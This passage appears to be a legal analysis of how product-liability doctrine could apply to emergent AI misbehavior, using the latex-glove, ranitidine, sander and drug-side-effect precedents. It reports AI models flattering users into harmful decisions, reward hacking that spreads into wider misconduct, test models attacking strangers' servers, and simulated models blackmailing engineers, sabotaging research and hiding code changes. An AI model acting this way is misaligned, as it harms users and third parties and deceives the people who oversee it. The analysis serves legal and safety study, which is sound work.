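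Section 2(a) is less restrictive than that general understanding. It requires a departure from the intended design and does not mention other units. If a car's drawings call for hardened bolts and the supplier sends soft ones for a whole year, every car made that year departs from the drawings. So although a flaw's presence in every unit is strong evidence that the design is to blame, it shouldn't be conclusive when the maker's drawings rule the flaw out.

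California judges have often treated a flaw shared by every unit as close to conclusive evidence against a manufacturing defect. Bexis (2025), writing on the same defense-side blog as Alexander, collects more than 20 rulings. In *Hannan v. Boston Scientific* (2020), patients alleged that the company had used raw materials unfit for human implants and had processed them wrongly. A federal judge held that this described a design flaw in an entire line. In *Patton v. Forest Laboratories* (2017), the judge dismissed a manufacturing claim because the plaintiffs were challenging all of the company's pills and not "a specific batch". A contaminated batch can therefore count as a manufacturing defect, however many people it reaches, because the contaminant was not part of the intended formula.

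Most of these rulings concern prescription drugs and medical devices. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California barred strict liability for the design of prescription drugs, which gave plaintiffs an unusually strong reason to relabel design complaints as manufacturing defects and gave judges reason to be suspicious. That bar does not apply to chatbots, but people injured by one would also be tempted to relabel a design claim if it required proof that a safer model was practicable.

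The closest precedent for a learned goal is *In Re Coordinated Latex Glove Litigation* (2002), a California Court of Appeal opinion by Justice Huffman. Christine McGinnis, a respiratory technician, had used thousands of pairs of latex gloves sold by Baxter Healthcare and developed a latex allergy so severe that she had to leave health care work. She blamed excess natural latex proteins on the gloves' surface. Baxter did not want the proteins there. Extra washing and chlorination would have reduced them, but Baxter presented evidence that these steps might also cause pinholes and tears in gloves meant to protect staff from HIV and hepatitis.

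A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded McGinnis $886,921.20. It also found Baxter negligent but did not find that the negligence had caused her injuries, so the award depended on the finding of a manufacturing defect. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Baxter had processed the gloves exactly as it intended, given what it knew at the time. Huffman also declined to separate the raw latex from the way Baxter had formed and processed it. A court that followed him would be reluctant to accept Herbosch's proposal to treat training data as a separate component.

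A California trial judge took a different view in September 2025, in litigation over the heartburn drug ranitidine. The plaintiffs blamed their cancers on a contaminant called NDMA and conceded that they could not prove an ordinary manufacturing defect. Alexander reports that the judge found no evidence that the manufacturer had deviated from its intended processes, or that the plaintiffs' pills differed meaningfully from its other pills, but still allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence for a "hybrid" theory. Under that theory, a process that puts too much of a carcinogen in every pill could itself be defective, because no maker intends that result.

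This is the most helpful authority for a victim of emergent misbehavior, because it covers an unwanted trait that a production process gives to every unit. But it is fragile, because it is a single trial court's order and the judge left open whether federal law overrides the claim. Bexis argues that the order contradicts *Gall v. Smith & Nephew* (2021), in which an appeals court refused to let a plaintiff substitute "a process defect for a product defect". The plaintiff in *Gall* relied on a federal inspection report that criticized the company's checks on its suppliers, but he did not show that his own implant was substandard.

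### What counts as one unit

Whether a learned goal "inheres in an entire product line" depends on which units a court compares. The unit could be a copy of the weights, a training run, a deployed version or a single answer.

If each unit of the product is a copy of the weights, the units are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal a learned goal as a defect. The comparison would only reveal a copy that had been corrupted by some error.

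A training run resembles a manufacturing batch because chance affects the result, for example through the order in which the software presents the data. Suppose a developer followed the same recipe ten times, and nine of the resulting models were honest while the tenth flattered everyone. If the developer released the tenth, that model would be comparable to a contaminated batch. If all ten flattered people, the recipe would be at fault, which is a design problem. These cases can be hard to tell apart, because a developer may train a large model only once with a given recipe and have no other runs to compare it with. Making the comparison would require paying for further runs, or at least for repeating the later stages from a saved copy.

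Deployed versions are easier to compare. A person who opened ChatGPT on April 26, 2025 saw the same product name as a week earlier, but the model behind it had changed noticeably. The user might well call the two versions "ostensibly identical", a phrase California courts use for the units they compare. McGinnis tried a similar argument. Baxter sold gloves from other manufacturers under its own labels, so a nurse could not tell them apart. Protein levels also varied among Baxter's own production lines. The court treated these differences as evidence about design, because they reflected how far Baxter's research had progressed at each place and time. OpenAI could likewise say that it meant the update to differ from the previous version.

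A single answer is a poor unit to test for a manufacturing defect, even though it is what hurts someone. Models normally choose their words with some randomness, so variation among answers is part of the design. Herbosch adds that an occasional wrong output does not by itself show that an AI agent is defective. Comparing answers with one another would also find a defect in a model that attacked 1% of the time but not in one that usually attacked. Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's system in most of Anthropic's unaltered replays, so its attacks would count as typical.

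### Whether a specification is a blueprint or an aspiration

If comparison with other units does not help, the victim needs the behavior specification to count as the intended design. McGinnis's lawyer made the equivalent argument about Baxter's staff, telling the jury that "their intentions were good, their execution was bad". Baxter had started trying to produce a low-protein glove in 1990, and by 1991 the scientist leading its research had proposed a target level of protein.

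Huffman rejected this because the targets were goals, not enforceable standards. Baxter knowingly sold gloves with a wide range of protein levels, and neither its own policies nor government regulations set a limit. If courts treated the targets as the design, he wrote, they would penalize a manufacturer for documented research aimed at improving its product. A developer that publishes high ambitions for its model could make the same argument.

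Two other rulings in Bexis's collection limit how far plaintiffs can rely on a maker's stated intentions. In *Schwartz v. Wright Medical Technology* (2014), the plaintiff argued that the company had not intended her injuries, so its device must have departed from the intended result. The judge replied that the relevant "result" is what comes off the production line. *Rizi v. Merck* (2022) concerned a vaccine that allegedly contained ingredients missing from the specifications approved by the Food and Drug Administration. The judge classed this as a complaint about design because the plaintiff did not claim that his own doses were contaminated. By that reasoning, a product can differ from what its maker told outsiders and still conform to the design the maker used.

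A behavior specification also differs from an engineering drawing. A glassmaker who follows the dimensions in a drawing, such as the thickness of the neck, gets the bottle. The specification describes how the finished model should behave, but training engineers cannot produce that behavior simply by following it. Alexander would probably put most of it among a manufacturer's "hopes and dreams", which he says are not part of a design.

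However, Alexander also says that in practice a design usually takes the form of specifications and release criteria. He faults the ranitidine plaintiffs for having no evidence that the pills exceeded a set limit on NDMA. If the manufacturer had set such a limit and shipped pills above it, the plaintiffs would have had an ordinary manufacturing defect claim. For AI, this suggests that a sentence in a specification becomes more like part of the design when the developer trains the model to satisfy it and refuses to release a model that doesn't. By April 2025, OpenAI rewarded answers that followed the Model Spec but had no launch test for sycophancy. If it set a pass mark for sycophancy and released a model that failed, a victim would have a much better manufacturing defect claim than users of the 2025 update have.

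Even a specification that doesn't amount to a blueprint is evidence of what the developer intended. The court would weigh it against other evidence, including the training recipe, the reward signals and the system prompt. Ramakrishnan thinks a system prompt can plausibly count as part of a model's design, whereas developers discover the weights by automated trial and error. Behavior that violates a clear line in the system prompt departs from something the developer wrote and supplied with the product, which is a stronger basis for a claim than a departure from a page on the developer's website.

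### The perfection tax

In July 2026 Mark Geistfeld, a torts professor at New York University, raised a more general objection to judging defects by the developer's intentions. Under the Third Restatement's definition, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's *manifest intent*, meaning what the maker evidently meant the product to be or do. Geistfeld argues that this works for physical goods but not for AI safety measures, because the designers of those measures state their aims differently.

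Geistfeld compares AI safeguards with an airbag, which its manufacturer intends to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If the airbag inflates as specified and a passenger is still hurt, it did not malfunction, because it did what its maker intended. AI developers, by contrast, typically express a safety objective as an outcome to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the intended design is the safe outcome itself. Every crash and every harmful answer that gets through is then a departure from that design, and the developer is strictly liable however carefully it built the safeguard and however unavoidable the failure was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", since the developer pays whenever a measure that reduces harm fails to eliminate it.

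Suppose one developer installs a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous answers and a competitor installs none. Under the outcome-based reading, the first developer is automatically liable for the one that gets through. People injured by the competitor's model could not point to a failed filter, and if the competitor had never promised safe answers, they would have to prove a design defect or negligence. The safer company would face the stricter rule, and one way to avoid it would be to promise less.

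The objection is sound if courts treat an intended outcome as an intended design, as the ranitidine judge came close to doing. The judge in *Schwartz* refused to do so, and there was no perfection tax on the plaintiff's facts. A filter that works as its engineers built it and still misses something would be like the airbag. But that narrower reading also defeats most claims about learned goals, because the weights are exactly what the developer's training process produced. The victim needs a reading broad enough to cover an unwanted goal, but the obvious candidate also covers almost every other harm.

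A measurable performance standard would avoid some of this trouble. If a developer specifies that a filter must catch 99% of dangerous requests in a fixed test, and ships one that catches 90%, a court can verify that the filter departs from its design. The developer would not be liable merely because the filter was imperfect. The victim would still have to show that a filter meeting the standard would have stopped the request that led to the injury. Geistfeld prefers to ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect.

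### The test applied to the four cases

The security-test intrusions in Case C fall outside products liability because Anthropic had not sold or distributed the models. If a customer's copy of Mythos 5 had behaved the same way, a manufacturing-defect claim would still be weak, since Anthropic chose that version over another and every copy of it has the same tendency. The faulty test environment is more like a cracked bottle, because it gave the models internet access that they had been told they lacked. But the injured companies would first have to show that someone had sold the environment as a product rather than provided a testing service.

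Herbosch's argument is most likely to succeed in Case B, where cheating spreads into wider misconduct, provided that a commercial developer caused the cheating by accident. An exercise that rewards faked answers departs from what its engineers meant to build, just as a soft bolt departs from its drawings. Unlike the bolt, however, the exercise is not part of the finished product, which retains only the habit that the exercise taught. Under *Gall*, evidence of a flawed process would not be enough, so the victim would have to prove that the model itself departs from its intended design, which again depends on the specification.

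The sycophantic update in Case A is most like the latex gloves. OpenAI disliked the trait, just as Baxter disliked the proteins, but it ran the training as intended, with the reward signals it had chosen. The victim's best evidence would be the Model Spec and the contrast with the previous version. In Texas, where *Ledesma* requires a deviation from the manufacturer's specifications, the victim would have to rely mostly on the Model Spec. A court that followed the California rulings would probably classify the trait as a design problem.

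The serving faults in Case D fit the manufacturing test best, because Anthropic's weights would not have produced the bad answers on properly working machines. The faults resemble the faulty sensor that Herbosch gives as an example of a conventional manufacturing defect in an AI system. They also meet both of California's criteria, since the bad answers departed from the intended computation and from the answers other users were getting. If a corrupted answer had given a nurse the wrong dose, Anthropic could not have defended itself by showing that it had tested the system carefully.

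The nurse's patient would still face obstacles. A court might decide that answering questions over the internet is a service. Even if it called the model a product, the defect must exist at the time of sale or distribution, and the first bug appeared on August 5, 2025. If the hospital had subscribed before then, the patient's lawyer would have to argue that each answer is a new distribution. The patient would also have to prove that the bug caused the error, because a model without the bug sometimes gives a wrong dose too. Engineers could send the same question through the repaired system many times and count the errors. If the mistake almost never recurred, the bug would be the likely cause.

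The 2026 complaints about Claude Code arose from product changes that Anthropic had decided to ship. To the extent that the tool worked as those changes specified, it conformed to its design, so a user would have to challenge the design itself rather than claim a manufacturing defect.

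## Misbehavior as a design defect

A person who cannot prove that a model departed from its intended design may still be able to prove that the design was defective. Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, they would need to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts usually decide this with a *risk-utility test*, which compares the harm an alternative would prevent with its added expense and any loss of usefulness. The fact that every copy of a model is identical weakens a manufacturing claim but does not weaken a design claim.

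### The objection that nobody designed the goal

A developer facing this claim will probably reply that nobody designed the goal, which emerged in training and surprised everyone.

Design liability has never required the maker to intend the danger. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Company* (1974), Homer Phillips was feeding sheets of fiberboard into an industrial sander. Its belts ran against the direction of the sheets, and spring-loaded rollers kept the belts from throwing the sheets back out. Someone had set the machine for thick sheets. When a thin one got in among them, the rollers pressed on it too lightly, and the machine threw it into Phillips's abdomen. Without intending the injury, Kimwood had chosen an arrangement of belts and rollers that would throw sheets back in certain conditions, and had left out a row of metal teeth that would have caught the sheet.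 The court held that a jury could find the sander defective, at least when Kimwood sold it without a warning about feeding it by hand.

For an AI model, the equivalent choices concern training data, rewards, tests and safeguards. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts look past a system's apparent autonomy to the choices of the people who shaped it, for example by treating its safety architecture as evidence of how much care they took. Bryan Choi, a law professor, objects that product liability treats an AI system as a discrete object and plays down the people who developed it. Sharkey replies that a plaintiff can support a product claim by citing a developer's decisions about training settings, data cleaning and testing.

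An engineer can trace a flying board's path from the belt to the worker, but often nobody can trace a learned goal to a particular decision in training. That makes it harder to prove that a different decision would have prevented the injury, even though the developer made the decisions.

### Drug side effects as a precedent

Medicines are the closest precedent. A chemist chooses a molecule for its effect on a disease, but in every tablet that molecule also has unwanted effects that researchers may not understand.

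Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times in infancy and early childhood, and her teeth grew in gray. Her claim against the manufacturer reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Declomycin is a tetracycline, and from 1956 onward researchers had reported that tetracyclines accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of animals. A 1959 article described dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Lederle's expert replied that only controlled studies could have established whether Declomycin itself stained permanent teeth. In early 1963 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a warning on other tetracyclines but not on Declomycin, because the agency had almost no clinical evidence about that drug. Lederle added the warning in December, after eight doctors had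 complained. An AI developer faces a similar problem when researchers find misbehavior in another company's model and the developer must decide whether its own model is likely to misbehave in the same way.

Drug makers also benefit from two lenient rules. Comment k to section 402A of the Second Restatement exempts some "unavoidably unsafe" products from strict liability if the maker prepares them properly and gives adequate warnings. Its best-known example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause severe side effects but prevented a fatal disease. Section 6 of the Third Restatement treats a prescription drug's design as defective only if reasonable health-care providers, knowing its foreseeable risks and benefits, would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that is right for one small group is therefore not defective in design, even if everyone else would be better off with a safer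 drug.

Developers would like the same treatment. They could argue that no one yet knows how to train a model without some unwanted tendencies, and that the models are useful anyway. Nearly every commercial model would pass a rule like section 6, because each benefits some class of users.

The reasons for leniency mostly don't carry over to AI, though. A chemist who changes a molecule usually gets a different drug, whereas a developer can retrain a model, restrict it or return to an earlier version and still sell much the same product. A doctor decides which patients should take a prescription drug, while most people use a chatbot without professional advice. Drug makers must also complete three phases of clinical trials and satisfy the FDA before they sell anything. Sharkey uses drug law as her model for AI partly because it combines regulation with lawsuits, so a manufacturer that learns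 of a new risk after release must take the evidence to the FDA or face claims from patients. Finally, patients accept a drug's side effects for a possible benefit to themselves, but a company gets nothing in return when a stranger's model attacks its servers.

The New Jersey court refused to let comment k protect every drug. The victim can therefore use the precedent to help establish that an unwanted effect can be part of a design, while the developer can draw only a weak argument for special protection from it.

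### What a plaintiff could propose instead

The plaintiff's alternative design could keep the same kind of model but change its training data or rewards, such as by leaving out a signal that encourages flattery or repairing exercises that reward cheating. It could also add a training stage or safeguards outside the weights, such as a monitor that stops dangerous actions or narrower permissions that prevent the model from reaching other people's computers.

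Alternative designs that don't change the model's weights are often easier to prove. An expert can test a filter or a permission setting in an afternoon, but retraining a large model to see whether the injury would still have happened may cost more than the case is worth. After running simulations in which models blackmailed people, Anthropic advised caution in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) about giving models access to sensitive information with little human oversight. That advice would help a plaintiff argue that narrower permissions were a known precaution.

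The developer might answer that its customer chose the permissions. Kimwood made a similar argument about Phillips's employer, which had bought the sander without the automatic feeder that Kimwood built it to work with. But Kimwood's inspector had seen that workers were feeding the machine by hand, and there was no evidence that he warned anyone. A developer that runs its model as an online service can often see what its customers let the model do. Sharkey would ask which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and for a tendency that only the developer has tested for, that party will usually be the developer.

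The plaintiff could also argue that the developer should not have released the model. Judges are normally wary of treating the absence of a product as an alternative design, because that would let a jury decide whether a whole category of product should exist. However, a developer that holds back an update usually keeps selling the previous version, which is a real product with a known record. Some courts also don't always require an alternative design. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court distinguished between whether a product does more good than harm and whether the maker could have made it safer without spoiling it. A product that does more harm than good is defective even if no one knew how to improve it.

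An alternative design must make the product safer overall. Extra washing might have torn Baxter's latex gloves. Similarly, a training change such as inoculation prompting can reduce one kind of misconduct while encouraging another.

### Whether current science supplies a safer model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best public evidence for an added training stage. The researchers studied a failure that Anthropic had found the year before. In fictional dilemmas, models with a strong goal sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The team concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover situations where the model acts through software tools. This finding helps a plaintiff, who can attribute the misbehavior to a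 missing training step instead of an unexplained goal.

The researchers first tried the obvious repair, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in dilemmas much like the tests. This reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

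A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked as well as the larger set of test-like dilemmas. The smaller set contained about 3 million tokens (words and word fragments), compared with about 85 million in the larger one. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitutional documents persisted through further reinforcement learning.

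An expert witness could present the advice conversations as a feasible alternative with a measured effect. They contain very little data compared with what developers use to train a large model. Anthropic has applied the team's methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

It would be harder to show that these methods would have prevented a particular injury. Kutasov and colleagues tested mainly small and mid-sized models, acknowledge that their evaluations could miss other kinds of harmful behavior, and do not claim that the methods prevent reward hacking. Their results also show why relying on one test is risky. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas resembling the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. An expert who looked only at the blackmail score would have overestimated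 how well the training had worked.

In later simulations, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models still sometimes altered records and hid changes to code. The simulations don't measure how often models cause real injuries, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of this kind of misconduct in actual use.

The date of sale also matters. Someone injured by a model in mid-2025 could not rely only on a technique that Anthropic published in May 2026. They would have to prove that the technique was practicable when the developer released the model. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also generally bars evidence of a maker's later improvements as proof of a design defect, although a judge may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the maker disputes that.

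### Weighing the cost of an added training stage

Suppose an added training stage would cost a developer $20 million a year in expense and lost sales. It would reduce serious incidents from 40 to 10 a year, and each incident does $1 million of harm. The comparison is then:

$$(40 - 10) \times \$1\text{ million} = \$30\text{ million} > \$20\text{ million}$$

Leaving out the stage fails the test. The model's billions of dollars of benefit to users don't change this result, because users would keep nearly all of that benefit with the stage included. The court compares the two versions of the model, as Hand's formula compares a bottler's operation with and without the pressure test. The break-even point is 20 incidents prevented, so a developer would win if it could show that the stage would have prevented only 15.

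If customers leave because the safer model is slow or asks needless questions, the lost revenue roughly measures lost usefulness and belongs in the calculation. But if they simply move to a rival that skipped the stage, the rival gains most of what the developer loses, and users as a whole may be no worse off. A court that counted both kinds of loss would reward companies for competing on low safety.

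Each victim must also show that the stage would probably have prevented their own injury. In this example, it prevents three quarters of incidents. If nothing distinguishes one incident from another, and the court accepts statistical evidence, every victim can show a 75% chance that the stage would have prevented their injury, which meets the usual standard of more likely than not. The developer could then owe $40 million, although the stage would have prevented only $30 million of harm.

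A less effective precaution could produce the opposite result. If a $10 million stage reduced incidents from 40 to 25, it would prevent $15 million of harm and be worth adopting. But each victim could show only a 37.5% chance that the stage would have prevented their harm, so the developer might owe nothing.

*The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (Peck, 2022) reports that Geistfeld has proposed a simpler benchmark for self-driving cars. Under this benchmark, the manufacturer should satisfy its duty if test driving shows that a car's operating system at least halves the number of crashes compared with conventional vehicles. That works where there are good records of how often people crash, but there are no such records of how often human assistants explain away a security rule or flatter someone into a dangerous decision. Also, a model that is safer than a person would still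 be defective under section 2(b) if it lacked a cheap safeguard.

### What the developer is presumed to have known

The figures in this example assume that the developer could have predicted 40 incidents. With emergent misbehavior, it may have predicted none.

Section 2(b) covers foreseeable risks, which include those that reasonable testing would have revealed. Some courts have instead treated the maker as knowing of the danger, whether or not it did. In *Phillips*, the Oregon Supreme Court told judges to ask whether a seller who knew of the risk would have been negligent to sell the machine. This test focuses on the product, since an unsafe machine is equally unsafe whether its designer was careless or unlucky. The court acknowledged that evidence for a design claim would almost always prove negligence as well. For instance, Kimwood, the defendant, had fitted a similar safety device to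 some of its smaller sanders.

The difference between strict liability and negligence matters when the maker had no reason to know of the danger. In *Harding v. Kimwood Corporation*, a 1976 case about a sander without an anti-kickback device, the Oregon court said that a jury could consider strict liability even if the company neither knew nor should have known of the danger.

John Wade and Page Keeton, two American scholars who influenced this approach, disagreed about how much knowledge to attribute to the maker. Wade would attribute what people knew when the product was sold, while Keeton would attribute what they know at the time of trial. Suppose that careful testing by the developer would have predicted eight incidents a year, that the best-informed researchers anywhere would have predicted 20, and that 40 actually happened. Suppose too that everyone knew the $20 million stage would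 prevent three quarters of incidents.

| Knowledge attributed to the developer | Incidents expected without the stage | Harm the stage would prevent | Is the design defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What careful testing would have revealed (section 2(b)) | 8 | $6 million | No |
| What anyone knew at the time of sale (Wade) | 20 | $15 million | No |
| What people know at trial (Keeton) | 40 | $30 million | Yes |

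The model and the injuries are the same in every row, so the choice of rule decides the case.

New Jersey adopted the strictest version, which held manufacturers liable even for dangers that nobody could have known about, but soon retreated from it. The workers in *Beshada* had developed lung disease and cancer after handling asbestos, in some cases from the 1930s. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and still rejected the defense, reasoning that "in strict liability cases, culpability is irrelevant". It quoted Keeton, who asked why a maker should be liable for a risk that only a genius could have discovered but not for an equally great risk that nobody could have discovered.

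Two years later, in *Feldman*, the same court held that a drug maker had to warn only of dangers it knew of or should have known of from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". The court required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available, and it confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey called the change dramatic in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986). Both decisions concerned missing warnings, but the court based its reasoning in *Beshada* on earlier New Jersey cases about design. The Third Restatement adopted foreseeability, as *Feldman* had.

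Attributing knowledge of the danger to the seller is less decisive for a developer than it was for Kimwood, because a developer may know about a danger without knowing how to remove it. Once anyone realized that the sander threw boards, a row of metal teeth was an obvious remedy. A developer that knew its model would attack strangers' servers might still have had no reliable way to train the tendency out. The court would then have to ask whether a careful company with that knowledge would have released the model at all, or only with strict permissions and monitoring. The Oregon Supreme Court allowed that selling a product despite a known risk can be reasonable if the injury is remote enough, the product is useful enough or the remedy would price it out of the market. A developer whose model causes rare and modest harm could therefore win even under a hindsight rule.

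### Who has to prove it

Under section 2(b), the injured person has to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. California reverses part of this burden. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it seemed about to tip over. He jumped off and was hit by falling lumber. The state supreme court allowed plaintiffs to prove a design defect in two ways. One depends on what ordinary consumers expect. The other compares risks with benefits, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court shifted this burden because most of the relevant evidence is technical and in the manufacturer's possession. It also told juries to judge the design with hindsight.

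The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the experts in the $20 million example can agree only that the stage would have prevented between 10 and 30 incidents. Whichever side bears the burden will then probably lose, whether that is a victim who must prove that the stage would have prevented more than 20 or a developer who must prove that it would have prevented fewer. Such uncertainty is likely to be common, because even developers know little about the effects of their training methods. Placing the burden on the developer also gives it a strong reason to disclose its internal experiments, because withholding them no longer helps it.

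Peck, a litigator writing about internet-connected devices such as cars and home security systems, expects the alternative-design requirement to have a "short shelf life". To propose a safer design, a plaintiff would have to hire experts to examine millions of lines of code and fix what the company's own engineers had got wrong. He thinks this would in effect immunize manufacturers, even those that had cut corners. He also argues that the test assumes a finished design, whereas manufacturers keep changing connected products through updates. He would instead rely on consumers' expectations and hold the manufacturer responsible when it is best placed to prevent the harm.

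Part of Peck's argument is stronger for models than for ordinary software, because an expert can read computer code line by line, but no one can read a goal off a list of weights and correct it by hand. Still, an earlier version, a published training method or a tighter permission setting can serve as the alternative design without the plaintiff having to rewrite the weights, and the developer's records may show that its staff considered one of them. Peck's prediction is most persuasive when the misbehavior is new and unstudied, so that the plaintiff has no published remedy to cite and the developer has no earlier model without the problem.

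The requirement was controversial before AI became an issue, as CALI notes, partly because it made every plaintiff produce a kind of evidence that had been useful but optional. Its supporters want that evidence to be mandatory. FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, an article for practitioners, welcomes a rule that would stop juries from condemning a design because of a single incident. That concern is fair for AI, because a shocking transcript shows little about how often a model behaves that way or whether another model would have done better. Barker's rule partly addresses this concern, since the jury still has to weigh the whole design, but it requires the company, which has the data, to provide the figures.

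Courts could make such a change without new legislation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that judges should adapt general rules to new technology case by case, because legislators who write special rules early have to guess how the technology will develop. However, the rule may then differ between states for years, which is a disadvantage for developers and victims.

### The four cases as design claims

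The sycophantic update in Case A supports the strongest design claim of the four. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk beforehand, so a court would probably find it foreseeable. The alternative design was the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI was already running. Because that version existed before anyone was hurt, the rule against evidence of later improvements should not exclude it.

The plaintiff should compare the whole update with the whole previous version, because the separate effect of the thumbs-up signal is unproven. OpenAI could reply that the update had other benefits, but users would have lost little by waiting a few weeks for them while OpenAI tested for sycophancy. Causation would be harder to prove. The plaintiff would need to show that the earlier model would not have encouraged the same harmful decision, perhaps by putting the same conversation to both versions many times.

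In Case B, where cheating in training spreads to other conduct, the release date would be critical. A commercial developer that made this mistake after November 2025 would have had a public warning and two published remedies. Inoculation prompting requires little more than changing some instructions, so even a modest reduction in harm could justify it. A developer that released its model before Betley and colleagues published their results in February 2025 could argue much more plausibly that the spread was unforeseeable. Someone harmed by that model would probably need a court that treats the maker as having known what was discovered later, and would still have to identify a precaution that was available at the time.

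Product liability does not cover the pre-release intrusions in Case C, but suppose Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's server while working for a paying customer. The plaintiff could point out that Anthropic passed over a version trained with alignment environments, and that such training reduced biased reasoning in a later experiment. But that experiment measured reasoning, not injuries. When Anthropic chose between the versions, it had little evidence that the environments helped, so it would have a good defense if its decision were judged by what it knew then.

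The developer of Mythos 5 would have a weaker defense for omitting safeguards, since its standard security filters would have blocked the incidents it studied in depth. If a developer sold an agent without comparable protections, a plaintiff could easily propose them without explaining where the tendency came from. A court using hindsight would also ask whether a company that knew how Mythos 5 behaved would have sold it without such protections.

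A design claim adds little to Case D, except as a fallback if the court finds no manufacturing defect. A patient who received the wrong dose could then argue that Anthropic should have added automatic checks to compare answers from different machines and remove faulty machines from service. An expert could use ordinary software engineering to estimate what those checks would have cost and how many of the bad answers they would have caught.

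The settings Claude Code used before the 2026 changes are an obvious alternative design. But the complaints were about poor performance, and a user who lost only time or money would generally have to rely on contract law.

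## Misbehavior as a malfunction, without naming the flaw

Manufacturing and design claims both require the victim to say what is wrong with the model, which often nobody knows, including the developer. But some accidents are so odd that a jury can reasonably conclude that something was wrong without knowing what. If a new car explodes at a traffic light, for example, the driver does not have to identify the defect that caused it.

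### Inferring a defect from an accident

The idea comes from negligence law. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man passing below. He could not show what anyone inside had done, but barrels seldom fall out of windows when people handle them carefully, so the court let the jury infer carelessness. This rule is called res ipsa loquitur, and Gladys Escola won her case against Coca-Cola under it. Section 328D of the Second Restatement sets three conditions: the event must be of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, the evidence must sufficiently eliminate other responsible causes, and the negligence must fall within the defendant's duty to the victim.

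Section 3 of the Third Restatement adapts the rule to products. A jury may infer that a defect present at the time of sale caused the harm, "without proof of a specific defect", if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The plaintiff does not have to show whether the defect was in manufacturing or design. Useful evidence includes similar accidents, how soon after purchase the product failed, and expert testimony that rules out other explanations.

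Some courts treat the two rules as alternatives. In *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that res ipsa generally does not apply to strict liability claims and adopted section 3 for them instead. Others think section 3 is too generous. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, a 2004 Texas case about a pickup that caught fire, Justice Nathan Hecht pointed out that section 3's first condition requires only that defects ordinarily cause such incidents, while res ipsa requires that such incidents ordinarily don't happen without negligence. Defects do cause vehicle fires, but so do arson and misuse, so a fire alone is weak evidence that the truck was defective.

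In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (August 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restricted the doctrine further. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands when, by her account, its airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The module that controlled the airbags had recorded neither the deployment nor the crash. Her expert recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did. The court held that section 3 is for plaintiffs who cannot examine the product because someone has lost, discarded or destroyed it. Other courts are divided on this. The court added that the claim would have failed anyway because the car was 14 years old and had been through three owners, several repairs and more than 93,000 miles.

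The inference that a defect existed at the time of sale is easier for plaintiffs to support with an AI model than with an old car, because weights don't wear out. A model that misbehaves two years after release had the same tendency on its first day, unless the developer has updated it or a customer has trained it further.

But the model usually still exists, so a developer could cite *Coates* and argue that the plaintiff should have examined it. The plaintiff could reply that examining the weights, unlike taking a module apart, would not reveal the flaw. The plaintiff in *Coates* argued similarly that the missing crash data was the "functional equivalent of destruction", but the Third Circuit rejected this because she had not tried the other tests open to her. A prudent plaintiff would therefore demand access to the model and replay the conversation many times, as Anthropic replayed its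 security incidents. If the developer had deleted that version, the plaintiff would have a much stronger case for using section 3.

The second condition is harder to meet when a person works alongside the machine. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient who sued the maker of a surgical robot on this theory. Surgeons had finished his operation with traditional equipment, and he developed lasting abdominal pain. Either the robot or the operation itself might have caused such an injury. An AI agent's user likewise supplies instructions and permissions, and the developer will blame those for the misbehavior.

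### What ordinary users expect

The *consumer expectations test* also lets a plaintiff win without identifying the flaw. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The wording comes from a comment to section 402A of the Second Restatement. The comment was originally meant to clarify that sugar, butter and liquor are not defective merely because they carry well-known health risks.

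The leading decision on the limits of the consumer expectations test is the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). A skidding car struck Terri Soule's Camaro near the left front wheel. The wheel broke loose and hit the underside of the floor, which crumpled upward, and both her ankles broke. General Motors argued that the collision would have broken them whatever the car's design. The trial judge told jurors that they could find a defect if the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and they awarded her $1.65 million.

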